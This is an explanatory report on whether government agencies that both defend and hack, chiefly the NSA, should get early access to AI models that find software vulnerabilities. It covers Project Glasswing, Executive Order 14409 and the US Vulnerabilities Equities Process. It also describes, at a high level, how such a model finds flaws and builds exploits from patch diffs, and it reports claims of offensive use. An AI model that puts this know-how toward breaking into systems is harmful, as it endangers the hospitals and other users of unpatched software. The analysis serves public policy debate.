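# Early access to AI vulnerability-finding tools for government agencies that also hack

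## Agencies that both defend and attack, and why early access is disputed

Some AI developers let chosen organisations use models that find security flaws in software before releasing those models to everyone else. This early access lets the people who make and run important software repair it before attackers have equally strong tools. Most recipients are companies and open-source projects, but governments want the models too, and some of the agencies that would use them both defend and attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American military and intelligence systems and also breaks into foreign ones. Britain's GCHQ has the same two duties. When a dual-mission agency like these finds a flaw, it can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break in. It can rarely do both for long, so there is a dispute over whether such an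 agency should get early access, and on what terms.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability (or flaw) is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. Some go unnoticed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The code that acknowledges network traffic was missing a range check and mishandled a list, which together let a stranger crash the machine remotely.

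A flaw becomes useful once somebody discovers it. Anthropic, the AI company where Carlini and colleagues work, uses a fairly simple procedure to find flaws. Researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and give the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain one. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, read it, guess what might break, and run the program to test the guess. A copy that succeeds writes a bug report with a demonstration. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

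The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning the maker doesn't know of it and no patch exists. Secrecy helps whoever found the flaw. An intruder gets a way in that nobody is watching, and a finder who wants the flaw repaired benefits from secrecy only until the maker can act.

The next step is validation, which means checking whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do. Anthropic has another copy of the model review each report, then passes the serious ones to people, mostly at six outside security firms. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Human review is the slow step, and Anthropic acknowledges that it holds confirmed flaws it has not yet reported because it lacks the capacity. Such backlogs make government agencies harder to judge,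 because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an agency is behind on reporting flaws or deliberately withholding them.

An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a flaw to break in. An attacker needs one, but a defender can often do without it, or develop it just far enough to convince the software's maker that the flaw is serious.

Disclosure means telling the maker about a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. In direct disclosure, the finder and the maker deal with the vulnerability privately. In full disclosure, the finder publishes it, sometimes without first telling the maker. In coordinated disclosure, now the usual practice, an intermediary helps the two sides work together, and the maker gets a fixed period to produce a patch before the details are published.

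The length of that period varies widely. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, unless the circumstances are unusual. Anthropic has used a 90-day period, but for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. OpenAI sets no publication date by default.

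Keeping a flaw secret helps defenders at first, because the software's maker can write a repair before attackers know to look for it, but the benefit shrinks as the weeks pass. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies published joint advice to software makers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They warn that a long embargo may not lower the risk, because malicious actors can find the same flaw on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. The advice concerns flaws on their way to repair, but the point about rediscovery, which the NSA endorsed by co-publishing the advice, applies whatever the reason for secrecy.

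Then the maker releases a patch. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came before the maker's public announcement in about 78% of cases. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. The model that Carlini and colleagues tested wrote working exploits unaided when given only a patched flaw's public identifier and the matching code change. So finders often withhold the technical details a little longer; Anthropic generally waits 30 days after the patch. But CISA and its partners advise against hiding the repair itself in a "silent fix", which users are far less likely to install.

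None of this protects a hospital until it installs the patch. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. Attackers often move sooner. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning a week before the patch is released. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so they don't show that attackers get to most flaws before a patch exists, but they do show that exploited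 flaws are now routinely used before the patch.

### Two missions in one agency

Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, which is the practical argument for keeping both jobs in one agency. The two teams can also share what they learn, since people who break into foreign networks learn which defences fail and people who defend networks see what foreign intruders are doing. In 2004 the NSA described both missions as serving the single goal of information superiority, because intelligence gives the country an advantage over its adversaries and protecting information stops them from gaining one.

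The NSA now describes its work as signals intelligence (collecting foreign communications and other electronic signals) and cybersecurity, and adds that it enables computer network operations. These areas also overlap within the agency, since the NSA lists "combined defense/offence operations" with government partners among the functions of its cybersecurity arm.

US Cyber Command, the military organisation that conducts offensive and defensive operations in networks, is formally separate from the NSA but has the same chief. The military placed the new command beside the NSA in 2010 so that it could draw on the agency's staff, infrastructure and expertise. Sharing a chief was supposed to be temporary, Perez reports, but Congress has barred any split until Cyber Command has the systems to operate separately. General Joshua Rudd took over both posts after a 71–29 Senate vote in March 2026 (The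 Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Critics think the combined job is too powerful for one person and worry that open military operations could clash with clandestine intelligence work, according to DefenseScoop, while supporters in both parties call it essential for quick and precise operations.

A promise to use an early-access model only for defence therefore depends on internal divisions in an organisation where one person leads both the defensive and offensive sides. Those divisions are also changing. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Rudd is replacing the NSA's directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The sources expected the agency's elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, to go under global intelligence, but could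 not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with industry. If the AI centre runs the agency's models, both sides would presumably use them.

Britain has made its defensive side more visible to the public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has its own name and head and advises companies and the public, but it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

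Civilian agencies such as CISA and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) have no espionage operations of their own that would suffer if they reported a flaw. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to AFCEA, an association for the defence and intelligence industries, it collects information about flaws, works out the risk with the supplier, and then coordinates the repair. The BSI is also a defensive body, and Germany leaves foreign intelligence to a separate service, the BND. But CISA and the BSI still belong to governments that do have espionage operations, so giving a civilian agency early access removes one conflict of interest without settling who else sees the findings.

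### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began its early-access programme on April 7, 2026, with a general-purpose language model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack; Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They tested it on flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test harness lacked the browser's outer defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. In another case, engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for a way to run code on somebody else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning.

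In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were less concerned about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. They describe this second ability as their greatest concern and a main reason for not releasing the model generally.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve members, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing an anonymous source, that the NSA was one of them. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's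 *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of each of these organisations could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In October Anthropic merged the project into a wider scheme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply.

Anthropic wanted the members to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Members were to share information and best practices with one another as far as they could. Confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic says the members had asked for, at first limited what they could share outside the group. Tech Brew reports that the company loosened the agreements in May so that members could share key findings more widely.

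Early access is designed on the assumption that recipients want to fix the flaws they find. This is normally true of a company searching its own product, as when Apple looks for flaws in the iPhone. The assumption is weaker when a recipient searches software that somebody else wrote, and it fails when the recipient wants some flaws to stay open. Anthropic's disclosure policy doesn't solve this problem, because it covers flaws that Anthropic discovers. A partner's handling of the flaws it finds depends on the terms it accepted.

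Flaws are slow to be fixed even when everyone wants them fixed, so an agency that reports one can't assume it will be patched soon. In about a month, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching them. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the rest had been reported only recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without saying so.

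### A flaw in a mail server

Suppose an agency with both missions uses the model to look for flaws in a widely used mail server, the program that receives and passes on an organisation's email. The case is invented, but it is plausible because Anthropic's published findings include a flaw in Exim, a real mail server, under a title that ends in "Code Execution". Overnight, the model finds a flaw that lets anyone who sends a specially built message read all the mail on the machine, and it writes the exploit too. A foreign ministry whose plans the government badly wants to know runs this software, and so do several hundred hospitals at home.

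If the agency reports the flaw, the maker might have a patch in two weeks, the average that Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. Going by Verizon's figures, many hospitals would need another month or more to install it, and some would not install it at all. The ministry would receive the same patch, since the maker cannot patch only the hospitals' copies. The agency would then lose a source of intelligence, which might have included warning of an attack on the hospitals.

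If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can read the ministry's mail until someone notices. The hospitals stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw, and the agency cannot tell them exactly what to fix without risking its secret. It could watch for signs that someone else is using the flaw and report it then, but by then an intruder may already have the patients' records. The model's abilities will not stay rare, either. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

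A supporter of access can answer that the hospitals were vulnerable all along. Without the model, the agency might never have found the flaw, but the hospitals would be no safer. The agency also has a real defensive job, including on classified systems that few outsiders may examine, and it will do that job worse if its tools are weaker than its adversaries'. Both points seem right but incomplete. Early access is justified as a head start for making repairs. An agency that keeps the mail-server flaw secret uses that time for its own operation instead, and it creates a working exploit that somebody could steal or capture.

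Much therefore depends on how often the agency would choose to report the flaws it finds. The hospitals can't easily judge this, because they can't tell a flaw the agency kept secret from one it never found.

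## Finding out which agencies have access and what they use it for

Judging how a dual-mission agency handles the flaws it finds requires knowing whether it has the model and what it uses the model to search. There is fairly solid evidence that the NSA has access, but little evidence of how it uses it. Official documents describe how the government obtains models, but not what any agency does with them. The NSA's deputy director has spoken publicly about wanting access. Almost all the information about use comes from anonymous sources, usually through one newspaper whose story others repeated, so ten articles may rest on the same two sources.

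### What the NSA does with Mythos

Axios first reported in April 2026 that the NSA, which carries out hacking operations, was using Mythos Preview, citing two sources. One of them said the model was also being used more widely within the Defense Department, which oversees the agency. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model. Axios noted that other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for weaknesses, so the NSA may have done the same. CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defence agency, did not have the model at that point, although an Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed it.

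*NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft software and comparing it with its other tools, and that the model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say whether anyone had used Mythos for offensive operations, what the model had found, or whether the NSA already knew of any of it. If the NSA already knew of some of these flaws, it learned that a commercial model could also find flaws it had kept secret. Any others were new flaws in some of the world's most widely used software, and somebody had to decide whether to tell Microsoft about them.

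The most direct claim about offensive use appeared in the Financial Times in early June. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. The engineers were also there to help the agency adapt the model for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were also helping with active operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

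"Would be useful" is a forecast, so the story is better evidence of preparation for offence than of the offensive operations in the headlines. A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the newspaper, arguing that adversaries will build attack agents regardless and that building a good attack is the best way to build a good defence. That argument suggests the work may not have been purely defensive.

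On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which ran in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model identified certain flaws within hours, which does not mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic had run the tests with intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing.

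This was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before real intruders do. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that nobody outside broke in and that the Associated Press relied on a single official. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays a post by The Economist's defence editor, in which another unnamed official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Warner, the named source, was therefore speaking second-hand, and the corrections are anonymous. But the accounts agree that agencies used the model to test their own classified systems and that it found weaknesses quickly. This defensive testing is the best-supported use of Mythos by American intelligence agencies.

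On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a panel, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say which models the agency uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one, but promised that people would always check that its use of AI complied with surveillance law and internal rules. Keeping a flaw secret can be legal, so software makers cannot infer from this promise whether the NSA will report what it finds.

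The same article summarises a New York Times report from earlier that month, which drew on current and former officials. They said the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model identifies weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In June, CPO Magazine had said the big question was whether the NSA had gone beyond scanning its own systems and Microsoft's. If the Times's sources are right, it had at least begun to. Finding a weakness in a foreign network is the step before entering it and does little to protect anything at home, though an agency could stop at that step or evaluate the model on a replica.

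None of these reports establishes that the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation, and none quotes a named official confirming any offensive use.

### A supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted

The NSA was doing all this with a product from a company that the Pentagon, its parent department, had tried to shut out. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and by early March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Tom's Hardware notes that this put Anthropic in the same category as the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE.

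Anthropic's two exclusions do not cover foreign espionage. An agency could break into a foreign ministry's mail server without violating either one, though the company's other terms may still restrict it. The quarrel therefore does not show that Anthropic would refuse to help the NSA hack foreign systems.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. In late August, Judge Rita Lin threw it out as retaliation for the company's criticism, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Anthropic's second case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label on September 25, with one judge dissenting. The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ruling left in place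 what Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a bar on military contracts.

The NSA kept using the model because it had an exception. Paganini describes an explicit carve-out from the Pentagon's ban, while Defense One, drawing on the Times, describes carve-outs "with the company". These may be the same exception, or one may be an exemption from a procurement rule and the other a relaxation of Anthropic's terms. A relaxation of the terms would matter far more to anyone worried about offensive use. Neither account gives the wording. The episode does show that a formal ban is poor evidence that an agency isn't using a model.

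### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The main public document on government access is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3, which covers early access, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, working with other offices, 60 days to produce a test for dangerous models and a framework for sharing them with the government.

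Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking how capable AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model can become a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify the threshold or describe the test, and the agencies share results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The clause then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Which determination this means is not entirely clear, because the previous sentence covers the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of results. Defense One takes it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Senator Budd's office, in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), reads it as also giving the director power over when developers see their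 assessments. On either reading, the head of a dual-mission agency decides after consulting CISA, which has no veto.

A developer can decline the program but not the label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute noted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The label has no direct consequences under section 3, but it marks the models that the government will ask for.

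Under clause (b)(i), developers can ask the government whether a model still in development will count as covered.

Clause (b)(ii) lets developers give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". These partners are the companies and infrastructure operators that would get the model before the public. The clause therefore sets an earlier point than the 30 days before public release that many news summaries describe, and the government can have the model before the people who write the software.

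That is a change from Project Glasswing, where Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. An agency could spend up to 30 days looking for flaws in the mail server before its developers could run the same model on their own code. A defensive team could use that time to protect government systems, but an offensive team could use it to collect flaws and write exploits while nobody else had an equally good way of finding the flaws.

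An earlier draft would have made the period 90 days. Trump refused to sign that version and spoke of protecting America's lead over China. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, praised the shorter period because developers could comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period also limits what the NSA might do in that time, though neither man's reasons concerned this.

The clause does not name the agencies that get access. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, most of which protect the developer's secrets. Any limit on offensive use would have to come under "use", and the order does not specify any permitted or forbidden uses. Section 3 also does not require the government to tell software makers about flaws it finds during the 30 days, although section 2(d) separately creates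 a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The order's closing provisions leave agencies' existing legal powers intact and create no rights enforceable in court. A developer that wants an enforceable limit therefore needs it in its own agreement.

Under clause (b)(iii) of the order, developers and the government work together to select the trusted partners, whose early access is meant "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The preceding clause, which covers the government's own access, states no such defensive purpose.

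It is unclear how voluntary this collaboration will be. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under clause (c), section 3 may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This protects a developer that declines to take part, at least on paper. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that this also leaves gaps, because major developers may stay out or the agencies may define covered models too narrowly. It also warns that a government holding sensitive details about many models becomes an attractive target for hackers. The risk grows with each agency that receives a copy of those details.

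### The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The ban on licensing applies only to section 3. Ten days after signing the order, the administration cited national security in directing Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released widely. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, but disputed that the security concern justified the step. The promise of a voluntary scheme did not prevent the directive because the government had used export controls.

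The withdrawal also affected the NSA. One of the two anonymous sources in Defense One's June report said some analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose access. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The official cited by The Economist's editor said the agency's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

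If all of these sources were right, the NSA had more than one route to Mythos and lost the one its defensive testers used. This is an inference from three anonymous remarks, and someone who made or relayed them may have been confused about which version they were discussing. Still, teams within the same agency may give different answers about whether it "has access", and their terms of access may differ.

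The administration relaxed its order within weeks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. While the limits were in force, more than 100 security specialists signed a letter urging the government to lift them. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". They meant this as an argument against taking the tool away from defenders, but it also weakens the case for denying it to the NSA, since an agency that can do much the same with another model loses little if it is refused.

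### The framework that followed

The framework under section 3 was due on August 1. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the document contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read.

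The White House does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, three sources told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and only companies in the process will get the details. It is unclear who the trusted partners are and whether a foreign government can be one. Any "use" requirements should also be in the unpublished text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for so important a technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The framework was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI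 models remains hidden*.

It is also unclear which companies joined. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting about the framework on August 4, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also lists Google. The White House announced no agreements afterwards. Three weeks later, Kosiba would not name the participating companies, and Defense One judged that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had begun supplying models through it.

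Some developers cooperated before the framework existed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review while the White House pressed Meta to sign up. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said later that month that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These cases show that the government was getting early access, but not what terms now apply.

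The White House excluded open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, from the programme, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). An agency can run such a model on its own machines, where the developer sees none of the work and no early-access condition applies. The agency also gets no head start, because the model is released to everyone at once.

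Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the government's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service quotes its aim of making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Adopted systems must be reliable, controllable and compliant with the law and government policy. Defense One reports that the memorandum also directs intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, supply models without delay and avoid depending on one company.

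That aim covers both defenders and attackers, since both are national security professionals. The executive order presents early access largely as a way of repairing systems, while NSPM-11 tells agencies to get the best models into their staff's hands quickly. An NSA official could cite the memorandum to support using a new model for espionage, but not to support reserving it for defence.

### Other government recipients

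An agency with "access" to a model might use it through the company's own service, run a version inside a government system, or receive it only to test classified networks. Defense One lists all three as possibilities for the NSA. The arrangement greatly affects how well anyone can check what the model is used for, because a developer can normally see some of what happens on its own service but may see nothing inside a classified network.

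CISA eventually got Mythos and by July was using it to scan government code for flaws, according to anonymous sources in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body that tests models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow developers to hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers need this to measure what a model can do, but an offensive team would also most want a copy without safeguards. In his letter, Senator Budd cites reports that the government has told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If so, outsiders are losing one of their few civilian sources of information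 just as the NSA's classified test begins.

Outside the United States, Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing added NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, according to Paganini. Britain already had access through its AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos independently. The institute found that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level tasks that no earlier model could complete, and was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute is a testing body, but Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they also have access through it. A list of recipients may therefore name a civilian body without showing that an intelligence agency has access through it.

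| Recipient | Reported access | Does it also hack? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview from April; parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June | Yes | Anonymous sources in Axios and Defense One |
| CISA | Mythos, by July | No | Anonymous sources in The News International |
| CAISI | Models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release | No | Signed agreements, in Digital Policy Alert |
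| US federal customers of OpenAI | GPT-5.6, from August | Depends on the customer | Defense One |
| US government, agency not named | Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber before release | Unknown | Google's statement, in Forlini |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | No, but the NSA's British counterparts report access through it | Axios |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Project Glasswing, from June | Yes | Paganini |
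| ENISA | Project Glasswing, from June | No | Paganini |
| NATO | Project Glasswing, from June | Some member states do | Paganini |

OpenAI's federal customers are a slightly different case because they got GPT-5.6 in August, a month after the public did. This was ordinary procurement and gave them no head start.

If one developer refused to supply an agency that can switch between models, the refusal would delay the agency, perhaps by the length of that developer's lead over its rivals. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI after the Anthropic contract collapsed. Cyber Command, which shares its chief with the NSA, is building systems that let it swap one model for another. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building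 its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the infrastructure had to work even if operators wanted an open-source Chinese model.

### Telling defensive use from offensive use

An agency's label is weak evidence of how it uses a model, so it helps to ask what the model was searching in a particular piece of work, what it produced, and who was running it.

The target is the easiest fact to establish, and it is often enough to show whether the work is defensive or offensive. Testers who point Mythos at the government's own classified systems are defending them, and so is CISA when it scans government code. If the target is a Chinese or Iranian network, the work is offensive or preparation for offence. The target is not enough when the software is shared. Microsoft's products run on both American military machines and foreign ones, so the NSA's reported tests are consistent with either aim, as in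 the example of the invented mail server.

In those cases the output is more informative. Defensive work should end in a report to the maker, a patch, or a change to the defender's own settings. Signs of offence include an exploit tuned to run reliably against one organisation, code for staying hidden after breaking in, and a list of weak points in somebody else's network. A working exploit alone doesn't prove offence, since defenders sometimes write them too. Comparing the date the agency confirmed the flaw with the date it told the maker is more useful. A long gap might be due to a backlog, but an agency that is merely behind should be able to show the maker's name in its queue. Nobody has reported any output from the Microsoft tests.

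The unit is the weakest guide of the three, though it still helps. A red team normally works on defence, while Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking group, works on offence. But the NSA is reorganising, and some reports identify the users only as "analysts", who could work on either side. No account names the unit the Anthropic engineers joined, but the reported aim of infiltrating foreign networks suggests preparation for offence, if the anonymous sources are right.

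A session can also begin as defence and end up serving offence. Suppose a red team is testing a classified American network and Mythos finds a zero-day in a commercial firewall. The testers are defenders working on their own agency's system, so the work is defensive by both measures. The team can protect its network by changing a setting, without telling the manufacturer, and the same firewall may also protect a foreign ministry. Up to this point the agency has kept any promise to use the model "only for defence", yet it now has a flaw that it can either disclose or keep.

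## Deciding to disclose or retain: the US process step by step

The US government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An equity here is a stake in the outcome, such as wanting the firewall repaired or wanting to get past it. The current rules are in a public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Disclosure is the default, and the government may keep a flaw secret only if it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Suppose the red team that found the firewall flaw belongs to the NSA, and the agency follows the charter.

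### What has to enter the process

A flaw must enter the VEP if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" covers anything the government has found since February 16, 2010, when the first version of the process took effect. A flaw is publicly known once its maker is aware of it or information about it is in the public domain. The firewall flaw is a new zero-day, so it must enter the process.

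Under the second condition, if an outside researcher had reported the flaw to the manufacturer a week earlier, it would count as publicly known, even though no patch existed and every one of these firewalls was still vulnerable. An agency could then exploit it for weeks without any review. That may be reasonable, since the manufacturer already knows what to fix, but it means the VEP doesn't cover all government hacking with unpatched flaws.

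The charter also excludes weaknesses that are not really mistakes in a product, such as bad settings, misuse of features that work as designed, and devices built with no security at all. Its scope is otherwise wide, covering commercial, open-source and government-made software, and the industrial control systems that run things like power stations.

An official inside the agency has to decide whether a flaw meets the threshold, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. In 2019, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to tell the congressional intelligence committees which official in each agency makes the decision and how they make it (50 U.S.C. § 3316a).

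The agency then submits the flaw "as soon as is practicable", with a description, a list of affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or retain it ("disseminate" or "restrict" in the charter's terms). This step has no deadline in days, so an agency with a backlog could hold a flaw for a long time without clearly breaking the rules.

The submission goes to the VEP's executive secretariat, which the NSA runs, so in this case the NSA is reporting a flaw to itself. The secretariat circulates information and keeps the records but doesn't decide cases. The first version of the rules, which the government released in redacted form as *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), put the secretariat in the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, and required it to stay neutral about the agency's own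 stake in each case. It also allowed another agency to take over the job after a yearly review, but the 2017 charter left it with the NSA. A neutral secretariat may work well enough from day to day, but anyone who later wants to know how the NSA treated a flaw depends on records that the NSA kept.

Under the 2010 policy, testers who found a flaw during an evaluation that a government body had requested could tell that body as soon as the flaw entered the process, before any decision on disclosure. The red team can therefore warn the owners of the classified network, who can protect themselves at once while hospitals and companies with the same firewall wait for the decision.

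### Replies, discussion and the vote

Within one business day, the secretariat notifies a contact in each participating agency. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. Suppose the NSA wants to keep the firewall flaw because a foreign ministry uses the product, and the Department of Homeland Security objects because American hospitals use it. Specialists from both agencies meet with the secretariat within seven business days. If they can't agree, they draw up options for the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent.

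| Board member | Parts named in the charter |
|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | None |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence Community Security Coordination Center |
| Department of the Treasury | None |
| Department of State | None |
| Department of Justice | FBI; National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
| Department of Homeland Security | National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (whose work CISA later absorbed); Secret Service |
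| Department of Energy | None |
| Department of Defense | NSA, including its defensive and signals intelligence sides; Cyber Command; Cyber Crime Center |
| Department of Commerce | None |
| Central Intelligence Agency | None |

Other agencies can join when they have a stake in a particular flaw.

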